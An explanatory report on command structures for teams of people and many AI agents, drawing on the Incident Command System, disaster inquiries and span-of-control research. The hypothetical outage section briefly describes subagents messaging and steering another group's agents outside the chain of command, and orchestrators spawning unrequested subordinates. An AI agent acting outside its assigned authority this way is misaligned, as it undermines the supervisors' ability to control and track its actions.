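# Command structures for mixed teams of humans and many AI agents

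## What is a command structure, and what changes when the subordinates are AI agents?

A command structure is a set of rules about who gives orders to whom, who decides when people disagree, and who answers for the result. Armies, hospitals and fire services all have one. These rules now matter in practice to people who work with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings. One person can now set dozens of agents to work at once, and somebody has to decide who may instruct them, how many a person can watch, and when an agent must stop and ask. Emergency services faced much the same questions with human crews, and US agencies settled on the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard temporary hierarchy for running a response of any size.

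*Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*, a training course from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines authority as a right or obligation to act on behalf of an agency or jurisdiction. Whoever holds authority can delegate some of it, ideally in writing. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome, and it is harder to delegate. A chief executive who puts an engineer in charge of an emergency still answers for the emergency. Escalation means passing a decision or a warning to someone with more authority, usually because the decision is too big for the subordinate to make. Span of control is the number of subordinates one supervisor can manage effectively. FEMA's guideline is five, within a range of three to seven, though it teaches that many incidents call for quite different ratios.

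### The Incident Command System

In 1970, wildfires burned more than half a million acres of California in 13 days, killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings. The fire agencies cooperated as best they could, but poor communication and coordination hampered them, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the specific problems: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies used different words for the same things, their radios were incompatible, and nobody could be sure who had authority over whom. Probably worst of all, commanders left the objectives vague or never stated them.

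Congress approved money for a remedy in 1971. The resulting programme, FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies), brought together the Forest Service, two state agencies and four local fire departments. FIRESCOPE's *Past, Current and Future Directions* (1988) puts the cost of the design work at $5 million. The partners formally agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, used parts of the system on real fires in 1978, and had it in wide use across Southern California by 1981. ICS is now part of a broader federal framework, the National Incident Management System, which US government departments still have to use, according to the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026).

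The incident commander is responsible for the whole response and oversees up to four sections. Operations puts out the fire. Planning gathers information, keeps track of people and equipment, and prepares the plan. Logistics finds the supplies, and finance and administration records hours and costs. The commander also has a few officers outside the sections, including a safety officer who has the power to stop an unsafe act immediately. Most of this structure usually goes unused. FEMA estimates that about 95% of incidents are small responses, and the commander adds sections only when the work becomes too much for the people already there.

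An incident action plan covers a fixed stretch of time, called the operational period. It sets out what the responders must do, who is responsible for each part, how they will communicate, and what to do if someone gets hurt. Small incidents can run on a spoken plan, but FEMA increasingly favours a written one as an incident goes on longer or involves other agencies. The plan separates objectives, strategies and tactics. In FEMA's example, a lorry has crashed and its chemicals are heading for a river. The objective is to stop them spreading into the river by six o'clock, the strategy is to use barriers, and the tactic is to build an absorbent dam between the lorry and the water. The commander chooses the objective and the strategy, and the operations section, if there is one, works out the tactic.

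Unity of command is the rule that each subordinate reports to exactly one superior, so that nobody receives contradictory orders. Assignments, requests for resources and progress reports must follow the line of authority, but FEMA lets people share other information freely in any direction, so a specialist can call a specialist in another section without asking permission.

Under unified command, the leaders of several agencies jointly command an incident that no single agency has the authority or the means to run alone. They work under one plan and from one command post. This is distinct from unity of command, the rule that each person reports to one supervisor, which still applies to the crews below them. Command can also pass from one person to another as an incident grows or a shift ends. FEMA requires a briefing for the incoming commander and recommends telling everyone on the incident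 about the change.

Software companies later adapted ICS for outages. Google's *Incident Response* describes a simpler version with a commander, an operations lead who works on the fault, and a communications lead who keeps everyone else informed. They also borrowed the fire service's term "freelancing", which means acting without orders or outside the plan. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a fictional outage in which an engineer called Malcolm gets involved without the knowledge of the person in charge and deploys a well-meant change that takes down the last working servers.

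The Incident Command System (ICS) is one of the best descriptions of what a command structure has to specify, though how well it performs in real emergencies is somewhat disputed.

### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

Agents can have hierarchies too. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that takes its task from another agent. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product built this way by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The orchestrator reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search for different things at the same time and report back. If the results seem incomplete, the orchestrator can start more subagents.

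Anthropic's engineers ran into familiar management problems. When the orchestrator gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", subagents misread the task or repeated one another's searches. The engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A fire captain would recognise most of these requirements. FEMA's briefing covers the task, its purpose, and the intended end state, and only the purpose has no obvious counterpart on Anthropic's list. Other problems were less familiar. For example, early versions of the orchestrator sometimes created 50 subagents to answer a simple question.

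A person can supervise an agent by approving each action before the agent takes it, or by letting the agent run while watching and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, move from approving towards watching as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approvals entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change in the style of oversight rather than a loss of it. That seems fair, though an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment, and most of these users were programmers overseeing work on their own code.

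Since then, software has taken over much of the approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that, for individual and team subscribers, an automated check would review each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Users had already been approving 97% of requests. By default, a person no longer approves each action and may not be watching. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is awkward during an outage, when most of the work tends to consist of such changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's freedom of action as a design decision, so it need not grow just because the agent becomes more capable. Someone chooses how much freedom the agent gets, much as an official chooses how much authority to delegate.

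### How agents differ from a human crew

A fire commander who wants ten more firefighters has to request them, wait for them and check them in. A supervisor of AI agents can add ten more copies of an agent in moments. The copies cost money, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. But supply now does little to limit the number of subordinates, so the main limit is how many the supervisor can keep up with. ICS also forbids crews to turn up unrequested, because they overload the commander, whereas an orchestrator can create new subordinates during an incident without a human asking for them.

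Software can also pause an agent, save its state and resume it later, as Anthropic's research system does after an error. Nobody can do that with a crew fighting a wildfire. But the pause stops only the agent, so it can leave a database change half finished while customers keep using the system.

Replay needs similar caution. If the system keeps a full trace, an investigator can review everything an agent read and did, which is far more than any firefighter could recall. Running the agent again is less reliable than reading the trace, because agents given identical prompts can take different paths and the new run may not reproduce what happened.

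A large group of AI agents can also produce reports faster than the people supervising them can read. During one outage at Google, which lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, the 41 people who passed through the chat channel wrote 26,000 words, or about 65 a minute. An adult reads about 250 words a minute, so one person could comfortably keep up. If 60 agents each reported 50 words a minute, they would produce 3,000 words a minute. Six people sharing the reading would each get 500 words a minute, twice what they could read even if they did nothing else.

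AI agents tend to make the same errors as one another, which seems to be the easiest difference from human subordinates to overlook. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from three different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The higher the correlation, the less each additional opinion helps. By a standard formula, if *n* equally accurate advisers have errors with pairwise correlation *r*, averaging their estimates is as useful as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) fully independent advisers. Sixty advisers are therefore equivalent to 4.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of people, and to 1.3 at the models' correlation of 0.77.

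Copies of a single model may well do worse than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found more agreement between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. Neither result comes from debugging an outage, and agents that look at different evidence should make somewhat different mistakes, so the figure of 1.3 is only an illustration. Still, a commander has much less reason to trust a diagnosis shared by ten copies of one model than one shared by ten engineers.

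Finally, an agent bears no legal responsibility. FEMA counts personal responsibility among the principles of accountability. A firefighter answers for their own conduct, and the commander also answers for the incident. If an agent replaces the firefighter, a person or company has to answer for what the agent does.

### An outage with one commander, five colleagues and 60 agents

In a hypothetical example, transactions begin to fail at a company that processes card payments for online shops. An engineer takes command, and five colleagues join: an operations lead, a communications lead, and specialists in databases, networks and security. The six of them have 60 AI agents, all copies of one model. Some agents read logs or compare recent software releases, others try possible fixes on a test system, and a few draft replies to complaints from shops. Most have read-only access, but about a dozen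 can change the live system.

In the obvious chart, ten of the agents are orchestrators with five subagents each, and each colleague supervises two orchestrators. Every agent then has one superior, and the commander and every orchestrator each have five subordinates, which matches FEMA's guideline. But 50 of the 60 agents answer directly only to other agents. Without the orchestrator layer, each colleague would have 12 agents to supervise, more than twice the guideline. Does a guideline made for fire crews apply to either arrangement?

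By half past nine the command structure is under strain. Within one minute, fourteen agents have asked for permission to act. Thirteen of the requests are trivial, but somebody has to notice that the other is to restart a database, which might wipe out the last few payments. The database specialist has told an orchestrator to leave that database alone, while the operations lead, who is responsible for getting payments moving, has told the same orchestrator to do whatever it takes. Three groups of agents report the same cause, and the commander can't tell whether they found it independently or all made the same mistake. Meanwhile, a subagent on the network side has traced part of the fault to software that another group is working on, and has sent that group's subagents a message proposing a fix. ICS would allow the message if it only carried information, but it's less clear how to classify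 it once the other subagents start acting on it.

The commander has read perhaps a fiftieth of what the agents have written and is considering stopping all of them. Would every agent stop, including the subagents that the orchestrators created five minutes ago? If a payment is halfway through when they stop, who is responsible for the money?

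## Does incident command work, and how has it broken down?

ICS seems to work fairly well for people who have trained together and face a familiar kind of emergency. There is much less reason to think it works for strangers facing something new. Even the favourable judgement relies heavily on the opinions of people who use the system, because researchers have hardly ever compared it with anything else.

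Investigators have documented incident command's breakdowns in far more detail than anyone has documented its successes. The payments company, with its six people and 60 agents, can probably learn more from the inquiries into those breakdowns than from evaluations of incident command.

### What the evaluations found

The most favourable evidence comes from a survey of highly experienced users. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, sent a questionnaire to 206 current and former members of California's 17 major incident teams, which take over the response to fires, floods and earthquakes that are too big for one jurisdiction. On average, the 122 who replied had used ICS for almost 18 years and worked on about 14 major incidents. They rated 16 features of the system from 1 (maximum weakness) to 10 (maximum strength).

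The predefined hierarchy scored highest, at 8.80. Uniform terminology, the modular structure and the incident action plans followed closely, and span of control scored 8.42. The veterans gave lower scores for bringing in public agencies other than fire services (6.84), for how consistently different agencies apply the system (6.61), and for bringing in charities, businesses and citizens (6.27). Agreement about who may change the rules scored lowest, at 6.23.

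Cole points out that even 6.23 is above the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so the respondents saw no outright weaknesses. That isn't very surprising, because many of them had used ICS since its beginnings and some had helped to design it. Cole was also an assistant chief in the state's forestry and fire department and had served on one of the teams. The pattern of the ratings is more informative than their level, because people with good reason to like ICS still thought it worked better among its own users than between those users and outsiders. Cole calls the strength among users "predetermined internal alignment", meaning that everyone knows the roles and the vocabulary before the incident begins.

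Changes of commander got a middling score of 7.50. Cole repeats one story of a fire chief who gave orders as an "advisor" for 90 minutes before taking command. During that time the crews effectively had two bosses, although the organization chart would have shown only one.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined the use of ICS in nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams, and concluded that it is a partial solution. They found that it works best when the people using it already form a community, when the work is routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working spring up around the response. They expected the federal government's attempt to base all disaster management on ICS to fall short of what its planners intended.

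Bigley and Roberts (2001) interviewed firefighters, watched a fire department's routine operations, and concluded that a hierarchy can deal with surprises. Much of the academic criticism of ICS starts from the idea that hierarchies do this poorly. According to *An Analysis of the Incident Command System* (Chang, 2015), the study found an "adjustable hierarchy" in which the structure changes, people move between positions, and authority moves between people. For example, a captain might run a search of the second floor, hand it to someone who knows the building better, and 20 minutes later be working under a former subordinate. Firefighters followed routines for the predictable parts of a fire and improvised for the rest.

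Bigley and Roberts also stressed how much work officers put into building and sharing an understanding of the incident. Without that, one crew's clever improvisation can easily endanger another crew. Their evidence comes from a single fire department, though, and firefighters practise together constantly. A county health office that rarely practises ICS can't expect the same results.

Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, studied after-action reports, interviews and testimony from two California wildfires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Responders had more trouble coordinating as the crisis grew and more organisations joined in, and they struggled when it was unclear who was in charge. Moynihan also found that an ICS organisation takes some time to build, which is a serious drawback if most of the damage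 happens early. Trust helped a good deal, as responders who already had good working relationships made decisions faster and spent less effort shifting blame.

According to Chang, informed people disagree so much about ICS because they are looking at different emergencies. Critics have mostly studied catastrophes such as Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina, while supporters have mostly fought fires. Both may be right about the cases they know. Chang also analysed official manuals and training courses, interviewed 28 people about how they had used the system, and identified nine decisions that make a response more rigid or more flexible, such as whether to appoint a single commander or a unified command. Depending on these decisions, two responses that both count as ICS can have rather little in common.

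### How much weight the evidence can bear

None of these studies compared ICS with another system under similar conditions. Researchers can't randomly assign real disasters, but they could run the same simulated emergency under two command structures, which would be more useful than another survey. Bailey (2016), in *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, did include a comparison group. The study asked responders in four Midwestern states about their most recent large response, and compared members of standing teams that train together with responders who weren't on such teams. But both groups were meant to be using ICS, so the comparison can help decide who should staff the structure but can't show whether a different structure would work better.

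The studies also can't really separate the effect of ICS from the effects of shared training, familiar work and mutual trust, which would help under almost any sensible arrangement. If a group of old colleagues handles its fortieth wildfire well, it's unclear how much of the credit belongs to ICS. The studies do support the weaker claim that ICS is no substitute for those conditions. During Katrina the federal government offered ICS training at the disaster itself, and according to research that Chang reviews, it didn't seem to help people who had never heard of the system before.

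Official reviews of emergencies can also be biased. Journalists at ProPublica, the Texas Tribune and Frontline analysed more than three dozen after-action reviews of mass shootings and found several whose writers had chosen not to criticise significant police delays. Studies that rely on such reviews will tend to make responses look better than they were.

Later researchers have found little evidence to fill the gap. Moynihan wrote in 2007 that there was no strong evidence for using ICS in every kind of crisis. Jensen and colleagues later reviewed what they called a "scant, but widening" literature and found signs that the system's usefulness may be limited. Hospitals have their own version of ICS. In *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System*, Bahrami, Ardalan and colleagues (2020) found 992 relevant documents and kept only 48 for analysis.

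### Uvalde, 2022: no commander whom everyone recognised

At 11:33 on 24 May 2022, a gunman with an assault-style rifle entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. He was inside two connected classrooms within a minute, and 11 officers from the city's police and the school district's small police force were in the building within three minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) describes in detail what the officers did next, drawing on more than 260 interviews.

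Five of the 11 officers ran towards the gunfire. Shrapnel from shots fired inside the classrooms grazed two of them, and everyone took cover. After three attempts to approach, the officers began to treat the gunman as a "barricaded subject", someone police can contain and negotiate with. Yet within four minutes of their arrival, a dispatcher had confirmed that class was in session and victims were calling for help.

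The school district's police chief then had officers clear the other classrooms, which took 43 minutes. At 12:21 the gunman fired four more shots. Officers moved to the classroom doors, assumed they were locked, and went to look for keys. They had a working set about 15 minutes later, but waited to see whether a sniper or a drone could find the gunman through a window. At 12:48 a team of Border Patrol agents and sheriffs' deputies opened a door, and about two minutes later they killed him. The first officers had arrived 77 minutes earlier. The gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers, and fired 45 rounds while police were in the building.

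The police response at Uvalde had an incident commander, but he barely took command. The school district's policy gave its police chief the role, and the Justice Department concluded that he was the commander in practice, with the necessary authority, training and tools. But he had discarded his radios on the way in, and communicated by phone and by talking to whoever was nearby. Neither he nor anyone else set up a command post, a staging area or a clear perimeter. Many officers arrived without orders. Some thought the gunman was already dead, and others thought the chief was in the room with him. Ambulance crews couldn't work out who was in charge, and police vehicles blocked their way.

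The chief did have enough authority to stop people. Several times he told officers who intended to go in to hold back, because he wanted to empty the nearby classrooms first, and none of the other leaders present effectively challenged him. Having someone only partly in command may have been worse than having no one in command. Since the Columbine school shooting in 1999, American police have taught that the first officers to arrive should go straight for the attacker without waiting for special equipment or a specialist team. Some of the officers might have done so if the chief had not been in the hallway.

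The Justice Department names the failure to keep pushing towards the gunman as the most significant one, ahead of the failures of command. Its recommendations on command are fairly conventional. The lead agency should set up a unified command as soon as it can, with someone from each main agency. Neighbouring agencies should agree in writing in advance who will be in charge, and use ICS for smaller events so that it becomes a habit.

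A Texas House committee, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ releases scathing report detailing the Uvalde school shooting*, wrote that a command post "could have transformed chaos into order". It probably could have, but order would have saved lives only if somebody at the command post had also questioned the belief that the gunman was barricaded. An orderly response based on that belief might have been just as slow.

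### The World Trade Center, 2001: two commands that did not share warnings

New York's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 suffered because the fire and police departments each had their own commanders. Hijackers flew one airliner into the North Tower at 8:46 and another into the South Tower at 9:03. Fire chiefs directed the rescue from the lobbies and from a post on West Street, while police commanders worked from the other side of the complex and had helicopters overhead. This account follows *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), by the national commission that investigated the attacks.

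The South Tower collapsed at 9:59. The fire chiefs in the lobby of the North Tower didn't know this. One of them quickly ordered all firefighters out of the building, but he couldn't tell them that the other tower had fallen. Many never received the order because their radios worked badly in a skyscraper and too many people were using the same channel. Some who heard it didn't know about the collapse and didn't hurry.

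The police helicopter crews had a much better view. At 10:04 one crew reported that about 15 storeys at the top of the North Tower were glowing red. At 10:08 a pilot warned that the tower would not last much longer. These warnings went out on police radio, which the fire chiefs could not hear, and the two departments had no reliable way to share them. The North Tower fell at 10:28. That day, 343 firefighters, 37 Port Authority police officers and 23 city police officers died.

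Not all of those deaths can be attributed to the missing link. Many of the firefighters died in the South Tower, which fell before any helicopter crew had predicted a collapse. The Commission declined to estimate how many lives better coordination would have saved, because too many other factors had affected the outcome. But it concluded that ICS had failed to give the agencies a common awareness of the situation.

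Unified command was the principle that failed. Two months earlier, the mayor had issued a directive assigning a lead department for each kind of emergency, but the Commission found that both departments still considered themselves operationally autonomous. It recommended that emergency agencies nationwide adopt ICS, with a unified command whenever several agencies respond.

The Commission thought that responders at the Pentagon had done much better on the same morning because they already knew and trusted one another, used ICS, and had planned as a region. This is about the closest thing to a natural comparison in the history of ICS, but the two situations were quite different. The Pentagon is a low building, crews could reach its fires, and commanders didn't have to evacuate thousands of people from above a fire.

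Agencies can make the same mistake on a much smaller scale. Bailey describes a 1997 incident in Tulsa in which a man turned up downtown with a container of unstable potassium cyanide in his car. The police and fire departments set up separate command posts at opposite ends of the block. Nobody was hurt, but to exchange information the two departments had to go through their separate dispatchers or send somebody on foot around the perimeter.

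### Manchester Arena, 2017: too much depended on one officer

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of Manchester Arena in England as a concert ended. Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry, and the second volume of its report, *Manchester Arena Inquiry* (2022), covers the emergency response.

Greater Manchester Police had an inspector in its control room, called the force duty officer, who took initial command of any firearms incident. At 22:47 the duty officer declared Operation Plato, the British plan for an attack by armed terrorists who move around looking for victims. Under that plan, commanders divide the area into zones by level of danger, and fire and ambulance crews need to know the zones before they can decide where to go. The duty officer did not tell the fire or ambulance service about the declaration.

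The fire officer responsible for liaising with the police also couldn't get through to their duty officer, despite ringing repeatedly. Unsure whether a gunman was at large, the fire service gathered its crews at a station about three miles from the arena. Firefighters reached the arena two hours and six minutes after the explosion. Only three paramedics went into the foyer while injured people were still lying there, so police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried casualties out on whatever they could find, including advertising boards and crowd barriers.

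The inquiry found that the duty officer had far too much to do. The police had good reason to expect this, because the same weakness had shown up in exercises before the attack. Saunders concluded that one of the people who died would probably have survived if the emergency services had responded better. His 149 recommendations included more support for duty officers and quicker coordination between the different services' commanders at the scene.

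This looks like a failure of span of control, though checking against FEMA's guideline of five subordinates might not have revealed it. The duty officer's burden came from calls, decisions and notifications, which can overwhelm someone with only two or three direct subordinates. ICS calls for handing over whole functions as the workload grows, but the person who needs to do this has the least time for it. A workable structure would probably make the handover automatic, for example by sending every call from another service to a deputy as soon as an attack begins.

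### Mann Gulch, 1949: the crew lost its structure and its understanding

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote areas) landed near a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana. Their only radio broke when its parachute failed to open. A forest guard who had been fighting the fire alone joined them, bringing the crew to 16. They expected a "ten o'clock fire", their term for one they would have under control by ten the next morning.

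Less than two hours after they had gathered their equipment, 13 of them were dead or dying. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had gone ahead to look at the fire and left his deputy to lead the others towards the river. After rejoining them, Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning about 200 yards in front of them. He turned the crew back up the slope and then told them to drop their tools. When it was clear that they could not outrun the fire, he lit another one in the grass ahead and told the men to lie down in its ashes, where there would be nothing left to burn.

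Dodge lay down in the ashes of the fire he had lit and survived, but none of his crew joined him. They had never seen anyone do this, and to them it looked as if he had started a second fire in their path. They ran for the ridge, and two of them made it.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, reinterpreted the disaster in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), relying on Norman Maclean's book about the fire. Weick argued that the men lost both their shared understanding of what was happening and their structure as a crew. They lost the first because the fire no longer resembled the one they had expected. They lost the second because the deputy had led for a while, the line had stretched out, and then Dodge told them to throw away their tools, which were part of their identity as firefighters. By the time he gave the order that would have saved them, they were closer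 to 15 frightened individuals than to a crew with a foreman. Each loss made the other worse, since people who don't know what is happening need a leader, and without one they find it harder to work out.

Weick suggested four sources of resilience. A crew should be able to improvise. Each member should keep every role in mind, so that someone can step in when one falls vacant. Members should also keep some doubt about whether they have understood the situation, and respect one another's reports enough to learn from them.

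The analysis is persuasive, but it infers what 13 dead men were thinking from a book published more than 40 years after the fire. It's hard to rule out the simpler explanation that the men couldn't hear Dodge or had only seconds to weigh an order that sounded mad. Either way, a correct order achieved nothing because the men who received it couldn't see why it was correct.

The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch would have lived if they had obeyed, but the officers in Uvalde might have saved children if some of them had disobeyed, so neither "follow orders" nor "use your own judgement" is a safe rule. Giving reasons with the orders would have helped in both places. "Lie here, this grass can't burn twice" is a better order than "lie here", and an officer told to "wait until we have emptied the other classrooms" can at least answer that children are dying in this one.

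### Did ICS fail, or did people fail to use it?

Supporters of ICS usually reply to cases like these that the responders weren't really using it, and that the remedy is to apply it more fully. Cole quotes a Pennsylvania emergency official who wrote that most problems between organisations are "caused by inadequate training rather than flaws in the system".

The reply is strong for these four cases, because none of them is a case where trained people applied ICS properly and it still failed. In Uvalde, no one set up the command structure. New York's two departments operated separately. Britain's emergency services follow their own joint doctrine, and Mann Gulch happened two decades before anyone designed ICS. These disasters show what happens when particular functions of command are missing, and ICS has a rule for nearly all of those functions.

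This argument is much weaker as a defence of the system's record. If every success counts as ICS and every failure counts as its absence, no evidence could count against ICS. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug during a trial. They normally keep those patients in the results, because a treatment is of little use if people can't stick to it. The US government requires agencies to adopt ICS, so the system should be judged by what happens when ordinary agencies adopt it, with their gaps in training and old rivalries.

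A lack of training doesn't fully explain the failure at Uvalde either. Many of the first officers had sufficient training in both active shooter response and incident command, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, although others had none. The chief had been trained in both too. Some of the district's training made things worse because it seemed to suggest that an active shooter can turn into a barricaded subject. Most of the officers from different agencies had never trained together, and Buck and colleagues would have looked at that first.

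It is also unclear which version of ICS people should have applied. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that the current national version is a simplified copy of the one California's fire agencies designed. Successive revisions merged positions without preserving all their tasks, and information sharing and longer-range planning suffered most. If that is right, an agency could follow its manual faithfully and still lack something the original designers thought necessary.

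A fair test of ICS would have observers judge how fully a team applied it before they knew how the incident turned out. Cole asked in 2000 how to distinguish problems caused by ICS from those that come with any emergency, and nobody has settled the question since. For now it seems reasonable to treat ICS as a good list of what a command structure has to do, and to be sceptical that adopting it will get those things done.

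### Four tests for any command structure

The four breakdowns can be turned into tests that work with or without ICS, and whether or not the subordinates are human. The payments company could try all of these tests in a drill.

1. Everyone involved can name the same commander at any moment, and that person knows they are in command and can reach the people they direct. To check, stop the drill without warning and ask all six people who is in charge. Then look at whose instructions each of the 60 agents is actually following. In Uvalde the answers would have differed from one end of the hallway to the other.

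2. A warning reaches everyone it endangers, whichever group receives it, and it arrives with its reason attached. Suppose an agent on the network side learns that a database is about to run out of space. The agents writing to that database need to know before it fills up, even though they answer to a different specialist. New York's police had the equivalent warning 20 minutes before the North Tower fell.

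3. The response keeps moving when its busiest person stops answering. Take the commander off the channel for ten minutes while requests keep arriving, and see which ones wait, which ones go to a deputy and which ones simply vanish. This pulls against the first test, because the easiest way to make command clear is to send everything through one person, and Manchester's police had done roughly that.

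4. When events no longer fit the plan, subordinates notice, and they still know who does what. The drill should include a fault that turns out to be something quite different from the first diagnosis, an orchestrator that fails halfway through, and an order that is correct but looks wrong. An agent won't panic and run for a ridge. It may well go on carrying out the old plan, quickly and in 60 places at once.

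## What limits the number of subordinates one person can supervise?

In experiments with robots, the number that one person could keep busy has ranged from fewer than one to about a hundred. Skill explains some of that spread, but much more seems to come from how long the robots could run alone, how much attention each one needed, and whether the operator had to direct them one at a time. FEMA's guideline of five subordinates falls inside this range, but little evidence supports it beyond the experience of people who use it.

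### From "three to seven" to one in five

FEMA's *ICS Principle*, which is still online, contains the older wording of the rule. It says experience has shown that a supervisor can effectively manage three to seven people, and that fewer than three is generally inefficient and more than seven is generally too many. FEMA's *Manageable Span of Control* contains the present wording, which gives only the figure of five, with no maximum, and says that the right ratio may depend on the type of incident, the task, the hazards, and the distances between people.

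Neither version cites a study, but both draw on experience that goes back to FIRESCOPE in the 1970s. FEMA's *Course Introduction* describes more than 40 years of refinement since then, which is some evidence in their favor. The veterans in Cole's survey rated span of control highly, but their ratings can't show that five subordinates work better than four or eight.

The idea is also much older than ICS. In *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937), the management consultant V. A. Graicunas quotes Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general who wrote in 1921 that the average brain works best when handling "from three to six other brains". Hamilton based this on workload, reasoning that two good deputies would leave a chief with too little to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most chiefs a ten-hour day. He added that a superior can have more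 subordinates when each carries less responsibility, so groups should be close to three at the top of an organisation and close to six at the bottom.

### Graicunas's count of relationships

Graicunas wanted to give this limit a theoretical basis. He argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates and overlook how those subordinates get on with one another. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has six relationships to manage. He has a direct relationship with each of them. He also has to deal with Dick when Harry is present and with Harry when Dick is present, because people behave differently in company. Finally, he has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick.

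A supervisor with *n* subordinates has *n* direct relationships with them, and the subordinates have *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships with one another. The supervisor can also deal with each subordinate in the presence of any combination of one or more of the others, which adds *n*(2^(*n* − 1) − 1) group relationships. The total is *n*(2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1). Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 100, and eight give 1,080. Graicunas concluded that, except in routine work, nobody should have more than five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

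Graicunas's formula counts possible relationships. It doesn't measure how often each one matters or how much attention it takes, and he admitted that he couldn't weight them. The limit of four comes from a separate assumption that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Those are exactly the figures for four subordinates, so the argument is circular.

The totals also depend heavily on how one counts. If each pair and each group counts only once, the figures for four, five and eight subordinates drop to 21, 41 and 283. With 60 agents, the full count is about 35 billion billion, which can't describe anything a supervisor does.

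Graicunas noted that a superior can control more subordinates when their work is unconnected. For example, the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them ran similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 1974) goes further, arguing that in business the span-of-control principle does not apply at all at the lowest level of supervision, where people do repetitive work and a supervisor can check individual output figures.

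Robotics has a similar distinction. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but can grow faster if they have to coordinate. For example, an operator using two robots to push on the corners of a box has to keep switching between them to stop the box from turning. Two AI agents that are changing the same database have to coordinate in a similar way, while sixty agents that each read a different log can work independently, like the infantry brigades.

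### Fan-out: dividing up the supervisor's time

Fan-out is an estimate, based on time rather than relationships, of how many robots or agents one operator can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can keep working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot when it needs attention.

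An agent that needs attention and then works alone goes through one full cycle in its neglect time plus its interaction time. During that cycle it uses up one interaction time of the operator's day. The number of agents that fit into the cycle is therefore

(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the operator's attention. The cycle lasts 24 minutes, so the fan-out is 24 / 4, or 6. Now suppose the operator also needs 2 minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing and find out what has changed. Interaction time rises to 6 minutes and the cycle to 26, so the fan-out falls to 26 / 6, and the operator can supervise about 4 agents instead of 6.

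The formula can also show how long each agent must be able to run alone for a given team size. If the payments company gives each of the five colleagues 12 agents, and each agent takes 6 minutes of attention per cycle, then every agent has to be able to run alone for 66 minutes, which is a long time to leave an agent unattended when it can change a live payment system.

Even these figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that only one agent needs attention at a time. In practice, several need it at once, and some have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a model of one person supervising several drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated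 system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. A fan-out of 6 would fall to about 4 with a 36% cut and about 2 with a 67% cut.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also finds the older fan-out models too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with what the person does. Neglect time, for example, depends partly on the machine and partly on how much its operator trusts it.

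### Is there a limit at eight?

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robot with a distant one. The same should be true of AI agents. If an agent can work unaided for three hours in a test but a nervous supervisor checks it every ten minutes, its neglect time is ten minutes.

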